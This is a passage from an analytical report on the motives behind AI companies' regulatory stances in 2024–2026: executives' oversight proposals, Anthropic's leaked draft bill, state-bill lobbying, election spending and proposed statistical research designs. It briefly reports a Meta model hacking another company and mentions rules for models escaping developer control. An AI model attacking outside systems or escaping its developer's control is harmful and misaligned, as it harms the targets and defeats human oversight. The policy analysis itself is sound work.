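The penalties depend on a company's global revenue, so Anthropic's larger rivals would face larger fines. If a fine were 1% of revenue, a company with $400 billion in sales, mostly from advertising, would pay $4 billion, while an AI company with $20 billion in sales would pay $200 million for the same offence. The clause could be a way to burden Google and Meta, but European technology laws commonly set fines like this because a fixed sum that would ruin a small company means little to a large one.

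### The proposals of summer 2026

Within five weeks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for overseeing frontier models. All three wanted outsiders to examine the most capable ones, but they disagreed about who should do it and when it should become compulsory.

| | Amodei, 10 June | Altman, 1 July | Hassabis, 14 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would run it** | A US agency, or private testers that the government authorises | An international forum led by the US | A US standards body that the industry funds and the government supervises |
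| **Is testing compulsory?** | Yes | Depends on what the forum's members agree | Not at first, but later for any model released in the US |
| **What happens to a company that fails** | The government can block or reverse the release | It could lose access to frontier models and markets | Nothing at first; later, no release in the US |

Amodei's plan would bind companies soonest, though with protections against political favouritism. Altman wrote in the Financial Times that the forum could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that he left enforcement open. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but it is much harder to see what a company is training inside a data centre.

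Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his proposed AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Under the plan, as described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would hand over models up to 30 days before release, and most of the watchdog's board would be independent. The rules would cover open and closed models from any country. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Hassabis published the plan as a personal essay, so it is weaker evidence of Google's position than a company letter would be.

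The day after Hassabis's essay, OpenAI published a more detailed proposal. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026), Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy, asked for federal testing, independent audits and incident reports. He praised the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although OpenAI had opposed California's a year earlier. He wanted other states to copy these laws until they amounted to a national standard, and warned against adding to them. Meckling's hedging firm would behave this way, because it can use a law that has already passed to argue against a stricter one. But OpenAI had been asking for uniform rules since 2024, and may simply have wanted them.

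The three plans were linked. Hassabis had spent months briefing the other labs, the Trump administration and European officials. On 17 June, at a summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, the three men had together called for a US-led coalition to set AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits the idea of a forum to Altman.

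### Why the proposals came when they did

AI had become visibly more dangerous. Amodei cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and Hassabis told Axios that recent cyber risks were "warning shots". Hassabis said that within 18 months, such abilities and far worse biological and nuclear threats could be inside open models that no government controlled. Every company sees evidence like this at about the same time, which could explain why several of them changed their stances at around the same time.

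Zuckerberg's stance did not change in the same way. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay came only days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. New evidence may have raised his estimate of the danger, but not enough to make him want a law.

Government intervention explains Altman's timing better than Amodei's. When Amodei wrote his essay, President Trump had already ordered a voluntary review process, which Amodei welcomed, but the harsher measures came afterwards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates the essay to 10 June, and Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates it to 11 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos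 5 models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everybody (Fortune, 2026).

Later that month the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Altman's article appeared on 1 July. Hassabis called the treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call", though he had begun promoting his plan well before then.

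A company that cared only about profit might now have preferred formal rules to improvised ones. Suppose a model earns the same amount every week, and the government will pull it from the market with probability *p* for *f* weeks. A formal review removes that risk but delays every release by *d* weeks. The company should prefer the review if

*d* < *p* × *f*

Anthropic lost about two and a half weeks. An executive who feared an even chance of the same treatment would expect to lose half that time on average, and so should accept a delay of up to 1.25 weeks. A 30-day review would be too slow unless most of it took place while the company was still preparing its launch. Altman told an interviewer in July that government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). We would expect those terms from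 a company that was hedging, but a sincere supporter of testing would also want it to be fair and quick.

Kahn called Hassabis's plan politically astute, because officials had repeatedly rejected licensing and the body Hassabis proposed would start out voluntary and outside the government. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, note that three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. Hassabis may have asked for what he thought the administration would accept, so we can't infer from his plan how strict a regulator he would have chosen himself.

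The three companies also shared an interest in rules that they could afford and newcomers could not. But they could already have afforded such rules in 2025, when Altman rejected prior approval, so this interest explains the design of the proposals better than their timing. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that threatened their sales, caused alarm only in mid-July, too late to have prompted Amodei's essay or Altman's article.

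The charge of self-interest fits Hassabis's design best, because the companies would pay for the body that judged them. Kahn gives FINRA as an example of what can go wrong. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although a consulting firm, SLCG, found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making Hassabis's tests compulsory. Hassabis also told Axios that being classed as a frontier lab would be a "prestige kind of asset", which is a commercial benefit for any company classed that way.

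Some of his supporters had little to gain from protecting the leading AI firms. Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box endorsed the plan, and their companies would probably pay more for AI if fewer firms sold it. David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation.

Public pressure is harder to assess because much of it reaches companies through politicians. Amodei wrote that a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI had made policymakers unusually willing to act. The midterm elections were five months away. He saw their willingness as an opportunity, but a company that disliked regulation might respond to it by offering mild rules to prevent harsh ones. The petition by AI employees can't have caused any of the three proposals because it appeared two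 weeks after the last one.

If Altman was only hedging, his interest in government oversight should have faded when the pressure eased. The administration missed its 1 August deadline for announcing the details of its review process. Yet in September he said that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI had let officials review its forthcoming Astra model, a process he stressed was voluntary: "But we of course did it." This is a weak test of whether he was hedging, because he was describing roughly what the government already wanted from him. He also said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after his 2023 testimony.

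### Several causes moving together

The difficulty with all these histories is that a change in stance could come from several sources at once:

change in stance = *a* × change in interest + *b* × change in belief + *c* × change in political pressure

The aim is to estimate *a*, *b* and *c*. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic became richer, its leaders saw stronger evidence of danger, and policymakers in Washington became more willing to act. Each change would favor asking for stricter rules, so Anthropic's record would look the same if any one of them alone had caused it.

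The other companies provide a little more evidence, because their circumstances did not all change in the same direction. OpenAI was a leader throughout, but Altman proposed licences when senators were eager to regulate, rejected prior approval when they were not, and accepted testing when officials had begun to impose it. His stance matched the political pressure all three times. That isn't strong evidence, since three coin flips would all match one time in eight, and his shift doesn't fit the pattern well because it began in 2024, while California was about to pass a bill.

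Musk wanted oversight of catastrophic risks whether or not he had an AI company, and Meta resisted binding rules both when its models were open and when they were closed. Together with Altman's reversal, these cases are enough to reject the idea that a firm's stance simply follows its market position. They don't rule out more complicated explanations based on competitive interest, because a firm's profits also depend on its investments, its foreign rivals and what it expects the government to do.

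It is harder to show that belief explains the stances that did not change. The five firms watch each other and face the same government, so they provide fewer than five independent cases. We also know what executives believe mainly from the speeches and essays in which they argue for their policies. Amodei's June essay, for example, is the main evidence that he now considers the danger proven, and he wrote it to persuade people to regulate AI.

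## Do firms back rules that cost them, and lobby in private as they speak in public?

A company's sacrifices and private lobbying are better evidence of what it wants than its executives' speeches and essays. If it supports a rule that would leave it worse off, narrow self-interest is a poor explanation. If its private lobbying is milder than its public statements, the statements may have been partly for show.

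### The limits of the two tests

A firm's support for a costly rule is evidence against a competitive motive only if the rule would hurt the firm. A rule that raises the firm's compliance costs may still help it by raising competitors' costs more. The firm must also take some risk by supporting the rule, and it risks little by asking for a strict law that is unlikely to pass.

A gap between private and public positions is also ambiguous, because lobbyists negotiate. Take again the hypothetical company that values a strict law at 10, a weak one at 6 and no law at 1. Suppose Congress will pass the strict law with probability *q* if the company pushes for it, or the weak one with probability *r* if the company offers that instead. The company should offer the weak law if

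5*r* > 9*q*

If the weak law has a 50% chance of passing, the company should offer it unless the strict law's chance is above about 28%. The text it offers in private would then reflect its strategic preference rather than its sincere one, and the company would look hypocritical if the text leaked.

A company that is really compromising should give way only where its opponents insisted. Bargaining does not explain a provision weaker than one those opponents have already accepted.

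### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company confirmed this the same day. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a confidential 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, that never mentions Anthropic. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and includes a $500 million revenue test.

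The draft would let the government block a model only in an emergency. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

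Those figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a company must address in its published framework. Anthropic's draft instead makes them a condition for stopping a model. A threshold that is reasonable for deciding what a company should write about can still be too high for deciding when the government may act.

Even then, the Commerce Department could not suspend the model on its own. It would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Hashim reports that Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency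 or official could suspend a model.

Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. The evaluators would register with Commerce but certify their own competence. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

The draft would override state rules on safety disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

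### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the same subject. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her to act.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Their first version, released in June, was 269 pages long. Its terms included mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). Semafor reported that this version would override state laws on developing models for three years.

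The table compares that bill with Anthropic's draft and with the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei published six weeks after the leak.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, September | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who examines models** | Outside evaluators, subject to standards or licensing | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators they license |
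| **Who can stop a model** | The government | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| **State laws** | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | Overrides them and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | States free to go further "in most areas" |

Anthropic's draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim credits it with good rules on companies' security, and with provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. All of these would also apply to Anthropic.

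### The critics and Anthropic's first reply

Critics concentrated on the evaluators and the court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that because evaluators would have no licence to lose, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. He thought the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, objected that a federal system replacing state laws should at least be able to change over time. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

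Calvin's point matters because suspensions are expensive. A company with $20 billion in annual sales would lose about $2.5 billion in sales if it could sell nothing for 45 days. That exceeds the draft's threshold of $1 billion in damage, so a judge who compared only these sums could refuse to block a model that was certain to cause that much damage. In practice, suspending one model would not stop all of a company's sales, and the disasters people fear most would cost far more than $1 billion.

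Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's June policy framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the language on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds.

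He mostly defended what the draft said about blocking models. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace hazards.

Mowshowitz replied that the comparison instead supported acting first, because a court can order an employer to remove an imminent danger before hearing the employer's side. He thought a dangerous model should come down before the legal argument begins, since some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He accepted that officials could abuse this power, but concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests first.

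### Whether the draft was a compromise

Bargaining can explain the draft's preemption clause. Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. Anthropic had also said publicly in June that it might accept preemption. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald reported that the company had asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. The dispute is therefore about whether the draft was rigorous enough to justify overriding state laws.

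The provisions on evaluators and courts are harder to explain as compromises. Obernolte, a Republican who wanted preemption, had already put his name to a bill with controls on evaluators and a government power to halt models. Anthropic offered weaker terms than he had accepted. Quartz (2026) had described Anthropic's June framework as requiring a "qualified" independent evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with letting evaluators certify themselves.

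Anthropic may have been trying to satisfy the Senate instead. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 was one that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were preparing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The senators might have insisted on a weaker text than Obernolte did. But Cimino defended the court procedure as good policy and did not say that Anthropic had accepted it to win votes, so the simplest explanation is that Anthropic wanted it.

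In June, export controls had forced Anthropic to take two models offline for more than two weeks, and the company was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label. A company with that experience would understandably want a judge to be able to review the government's decisions. It might want this to protect its sales, or because it sincerely feared that an administration would use safety rules to punish its critics.

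The draft does not fit the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules in order to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would ask for audits that small firms could not afford, but Anthropic's draft allowed cheap ones and included a revenue test. The draft fits a different kind of self-interest, that of a large company that wants predictable rules, one regulator in place of many, and protection from sudden orders. Critics who call Anthropic's proposals too strict and critics who call them too weak both say it is acting in its own interest, but they cannot both be right about what that interest is.

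Another claim about Anthropic's private lobbying is too vague to use. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the political newsletter Punchbowl, citing unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate bill on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic thought the bill too strict or too weak.

### Amodei's five principles

Even before the draft's last edit, Amodei had been asking for more than it contained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether such new ideas could become legislation. That reasonably explains why a draft finished the same month left them out, but it does not explain why the rules on evaluators were weak.

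On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block both public releases and internal use or training.
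3. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

He also reversed the draft's approach to state laws. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that any federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed with both points.

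The midterm elections came between the draft and the essay, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. If Anthropic had offered preemption in September because it needed Republican votes, it had much less reason to do so in November. We would expect this change from a company that had wanted stricter rules all along.

But the elections may also have made strict proposals safer to support. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate. If Cohen is right, Anthropic circulated a mild bill when Congress might have passed it, then asked for a strict law when it probably could not be enacted. A company that only wanted credit for supporting regulation would do the same. Anthropic's next bill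 text for Congress will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay, particularly if the text includes licensed evaluators and lets the government block models quickly.

Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and Amodei said it had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A two-month delay is a real sacrifice if competitors do not wait as well. But outsiders cannot easily check when training would otherwise have begun, and Anthropic can drop a voluntary rule at any time.

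In early December Amodei said he had not read the leaked draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, but his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document, and the draft's language on preemption was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally take part in lobbying over the coming months.

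If Amodei's account is accurate, the draft suggests that a founder's beliefs do not automatically determine what his company's lobbyists ask for, and it is poor evidence that he says one thing and believes another. His account differs slightly from that of Cimino, who had presented the draft as a translation of Anthropic's framework, not as work that went too far. It is also surprising that Amodei did not read the legislation his company was proposing, since he had written in January that legislation was the only solution to the race between AI companies.

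### The amendments to SB 1047

Anthropic made its requests on SB 1047 publicly, so they are better evidence of whether it backs costly rules than of whether its private lobbying matches its public statements. The original bill would have let California's Attorney General sue a developer over inadequate safety practices before any harm had occurred. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked legislators to limit such lawsuits mainly to companies that had no safety plan, lied about their plan or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. Under its proposal, companies would decide what their plans contained. If a disaster happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

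Anthropic also wanted to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models, a requirement that data centres identify their largest customers, and pricing rules for computing power, and to narrow the protections for whistleblowers. In August, legislators dropped the agency and most of the penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred. They kept the customer identification requirement and whistleblower protections broader than Anthropic had asked for.

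Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state should punish bad results and leave companies free to experiment. Amodei later said this uncertainty was why he had mixed feelings about the bill. EconoTimes reports that in December 2026 he also said he had worked on a substitute for it.

Critics answer that punishment after a catastrophe comes too late and may be too small to deter one. Suppose a company worth $20 billion could spend $500 million to reduce the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $2 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would save it at most $200 million on average, and the company would not spend the money. A regulator who could act beforehand might require the precaution.

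Amodei now accepts at least part of this argument. In his November essay he asked for regulation, disagreeing with people who think liability alone is enough. The amendments would also have reduced costs for Anthropic and everybody else.

SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic supports rules that hurt it, especially as the company never asked the governor to sign. But a company that cared only about cost could have opposed the bill, as OpenAI and Google did. Unnamed sources say Anthropic was more hostile to the bill in private than in its letters, but no published document confirms this.

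### OpenAI in Brussels and Sacramento

OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's AI Act became public in June 2023, when Time magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission. The law placed heavy duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, on "high-risk" AI systems. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It also opposed an amendment that would have put systems such as ChatGPT in the high-risk category if they produced content that people could mistake for human work.

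The European Parliament's June 2023 version put general-purpose models in a separate category with lighter duties, rather than treating them as high-risk by default. OpenAI told Time that it had supported the new category and had written its paper at the request of European policymakers.

The documents drew attention because Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency only a month earlier. But OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before that hearing, so it does not show the company saying different things at the same time. The rules also differed, as Altman wanted licences for models above a capability threshold, while the European amendment would have covered products OpenAI already sold. He also objected publicly, telling reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might have to leave Europe if it could not comply, though he withdrew the remark within days.

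OpenAI's conduct in Europe is better evidence of self-interest than of deceit. It resisted a detailed rule that would soon have cost it money, while its chief executive supported an American licensing system that did not exist. Anthropic's public and private positions were closer together in time, because it was publicly asking for strict rules in the same months as its leaked draft. A critic who calls OpenAI insincere over the European documents should judge Anthropic at least as harshly for the draft, unless Anthropic's later conduct supports the explanation that its staff made a mistake.

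OpenAI made its main request on SB 53 publicly. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had already agreed to the code, so it would have had little more to do under this proposal. Meta had refused to sign the code, so it would have needed a federal agreement to avoid the state's own requirements. The proposal would have reduced OpenAI's costs relative to Meta's, but it was also a sensible way to spare companies duplicate work.

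That October, Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI that demanded, among other things, his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had helped sponsor. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its legal fight with Elon Musk and that it wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode's opposition to its restructuring. Encode said Musk had not funded it. The request for messages about SB 53 is hard to connect with OpenAI's stated purpose, but a broad legal demand doesn't prove that OpenAI planned to defeat the bill.

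On SB 53, OpenAI fails the first test, whether a firm backs rules that cost it, because it opposed a law that would have been fairly cheap to comply with. Cost may not have been its reason, though, since it had long asked for national rules instead.

### Money for elections and lobbying

Political spending is harder to dismiss than a speech because it costs money. American companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, but they can give unlimited amounts to independent groups that campaign for or against those candidates. Three sets of groups spent heavily on AI policy before the 2026 elections.

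| Group | Whose money | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future** | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; personal gifts from Greg and Anna Brockman and others | $125 million planned for 2026 | Lighter regulation and national rules in place of state ones |
| **Public First Action** | Anthropic and other donors | $20 million from Anthropic | Safety rules for AI |
| **Meta's groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project** | Meta | $65 million planned | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |

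Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports the first two amounts, and the New York Times reported Meta's in February 2026. They are plans and pledges at different stages, so actual spending may differ.

Anthropic and Meta each spent company money to help candidates who agreed with them about AI regulation. This is direct evidence of the companies' positions, but not of their motives. In the worked example about compliance costs, a law that closed ten small competitors would bring a large firm $550 million a year in extra profit. A $20 million gift would pay for itself within a year if it made the law about four percentage points more likely. If the law closed only one competitor and brought in $10 million a year, the gift would almost certainly lose money.

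The gift was also small for Anthropic, about 0.14% of the $14 billion in annual revenue it was then reporting. It is still somewhat better evidence of sincerity than endorsing a bill, because it cost more and annoyed an administration that wanted fewer state rules. But Anthropic announced the gift publicly, and a company seeking a reputation for responsibility would have done the same.

The Brockmans' gifts are personal, so they don't count as OpenAI's official position. According to CNBC, OpenAI told its staff in February that the company itself would not give to such groups. But Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and the company may benefit from his giving without having to defend it. Bonica's finding that executives' donations usually follow their ideology is of limited help here, because Brockman gave to a group focused on AI regulation, which affects his own industry. For Meta, the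 distinction between personal and company giving hardly matters, since Zuckerberg controls the company's votes and can spend its money on policies he prefers.

Leading the Future and Public First Action each support both Republicans and Democrats through separate affiliates. If general ideology explained the donations, donors who favor lighter regulation would probably give mostly to Republicans. The donors seem to care more about a candidate's position on AI than about party, as we would expect whether they were motivated by beliefs about AI's risks or by commercial interest.

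In the race for a congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and an affiliate of Public First Action supported him. The early advertisements against Bores were mostly about his former job at the data company Palantir and its work for immigration authorities, so voters would not have learned from them that the donors' main concern was AI regulation. Hashim lists Bores among the critics of Anthropic's leaked draft, so the company's money evidently did not buy his agreement.

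Lobbying reports reveal less than election spending does. For 2024, Meta reported about $24 million in federal lobbying on all subjects, OpenAI about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million. Companies must name the bills they lobbied on, but they need not say whether they supported or opposed them, or publish the texts they give to legislators. Anthropic's draft is public only because somebody leaked it, and a comparable document from OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI might show a gap just as large.

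## Research designs that could separate the explanations

Companies rarely disclose their private lobbying, so researchers know more about how AI firms influence policy than about why the firms want particular rules. To study motives, researchers would need to measure each firm's interests and beliefs independently of its stance on regulation, and to look at more than one bill.

### What researchers have studied

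Much lobbying takes place at dinners and in private meetings. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues therefore held 17 interviews with people who had seen some of it, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and the funding of academics in 10.

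The interviews give little support to the idea that leading firms want strict rules to keep out competitors. Most interviewees worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One said developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, which is no longer true. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost billions of dollars.

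Interviewees disagreed about why firms sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies really put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies wanted to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. The interviews cannot settle this, because Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Their interviewees judged motives from outside, in early 2024, months before the firms wrote their letters about SB 1047.

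*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies benefit legally from their safety and privacy technology. Some of it helps a company avoid existing law. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops without showing each other readable customer records. A company that does this can argue that privacy law does not cover the data.

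Yew and Judge point out that companies call their safety tests rigorous when defending voluntary policies, but call the science of testing immature when legislators propose binding rules. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic described that immaturity as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge's argument is conceptual, with no sample, and its examples are ones that fit. They accept that the technology may also work as advertised. A company that sincerely thought the tests were immature would have written the same letter, so the letter can't show which motive was at work. Later conduct could, because a sincere company should accept binding tests as the science improves, while one that wanted delay would find another objection. Anthropic did ask for compulsory testing in June 2026, but the draft bill it circulated that autumn let evaluators certify their own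 competence.

The largest of these studies uses public comments, which federal agencies must consider before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and unusable attachments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

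Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. This is evidence against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least in public comments. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which suggests that firms may leave legal arguments to their associations.

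Tran and colleagues did not record what each comment asked for, and they treated businesses as a single group, so their results cannot explain why Anthropic and Meta disagree. But the comments are public, dated and signed, so a researcher could code each company's position on each part of a proposal.

### A panel of firms, provisions and dates

A data set that follows the same firms over time is called a panel. For AI regulation, each row could record one firm's stance on one provision of a bill at one date, scored from −2 for strong opposition to +2 for strong support. A simple model would be

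stance = firm + provision + date + *a* × interest + *b* × belief + *c* × mission + error

Researchers would score each firm's interest in each provision, and its belief and mission at each date, then estimate *a*, *b* and *c*. The provision term accounts for some provisions being unpopular with everybody, and the date term accounts for changes in the political mood.

The firm term is a "fixed effect", a separate constant for each company. It accounts for everything about the company that stays the same, such as Google's dependence on advertising. Without it, a researcher might attribute a difference between companies to a founder's fears when it had some other permanent cause.

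A founder's beliefs may also stay the same. A regression with firm fixed effects uses only departures from each firm's own average. If a founder put the risk of catastrophe at 20% in 2024, 2025 and 2026, every departure is zero, so the model can't estimate *b* from his company even if his belief determined everything it did. Anthropic's charter purpose raises the same problem for *c*.

The best existing example of such a panel comes from *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026), but it covers other subjects. The paper uses language models to find 9,917 public stances that 836 large listed companies took between 2008 and 2025 on nine partisan issues, most often climate change. Companies with more Democratic employees, executives and directors took more liberal stances. Adding firm fixed effects weakened most of these links, but the link with directors'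 politics remained.

The links may have shrunk because politics mattered less than it had seemed, or because the politics of a company's staff changed too little to measure. Either way, the results may not apply to AI bills, because only 3% of the stances supported a policy by citing the company's interests, whereas a safety bill directly affects an AI firm's main business.

A researcher can get around the fixed effects by asking which provisions a worried founder supports. Outside experts would score how much each provision reduces catastrophic risk, from 0 to 3, and the model would replace *b* × belief with

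*b* × belief × risk reduction

If a founder puts the risk at 20%, multiplying that percentage by the provision's score gives 0 for a provision that does nothing about catastrophe and 60 for one that does a lot. For a founder who puts it at 1%, the results are 0 and 3. This product varies across provisions within each firm, so the firm constant cannot absorb it. If belief matters, the first founder's company should distinguish much more sharply between useful and useless provisions than the second's.

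Scoring a firm's position on each provision of a bill would show differences that a single score for the whole bill would hide. On SB 1047, for example, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the pricing rules for computing power. That request is easy to reconcile with a fear of catastrophe, because the rules would have done little to prevent one. Its request to limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred is harder to reconcile with that fear.

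### Why seven firms are too few

Adding Microsoft and Amazon to the five frontier firms would make seven. Suppose three have worried founders, four do not, and a researcher ranks all seven by their support for strict rules. There are 35 ways to choose three firms from seven, so even if belief made no difference, the three firms with worried founders would take the top three places by chance 1 time in 35 (2.9%). If they came first, second and fourth, the probability of a result at least that strong would be 2 in 35 (5.7%), which misses the usual 5% threshold.

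With only five firms, two of them worried, even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in ten. These calculations also compare the firms on belief alone, without allowing for their interests, missions or politics.

Coding separate provisions gives many more observations, but fewer independent ones than it seems. Seven firms' stances on ten bills make 70 observations, and eight provisions per bill make 560. One firm's stances resemble each other, however. If *m* is the number of observations per firm and *r* the correlation between them, the number of independent observations that a total of *N* is worth is roughly

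*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

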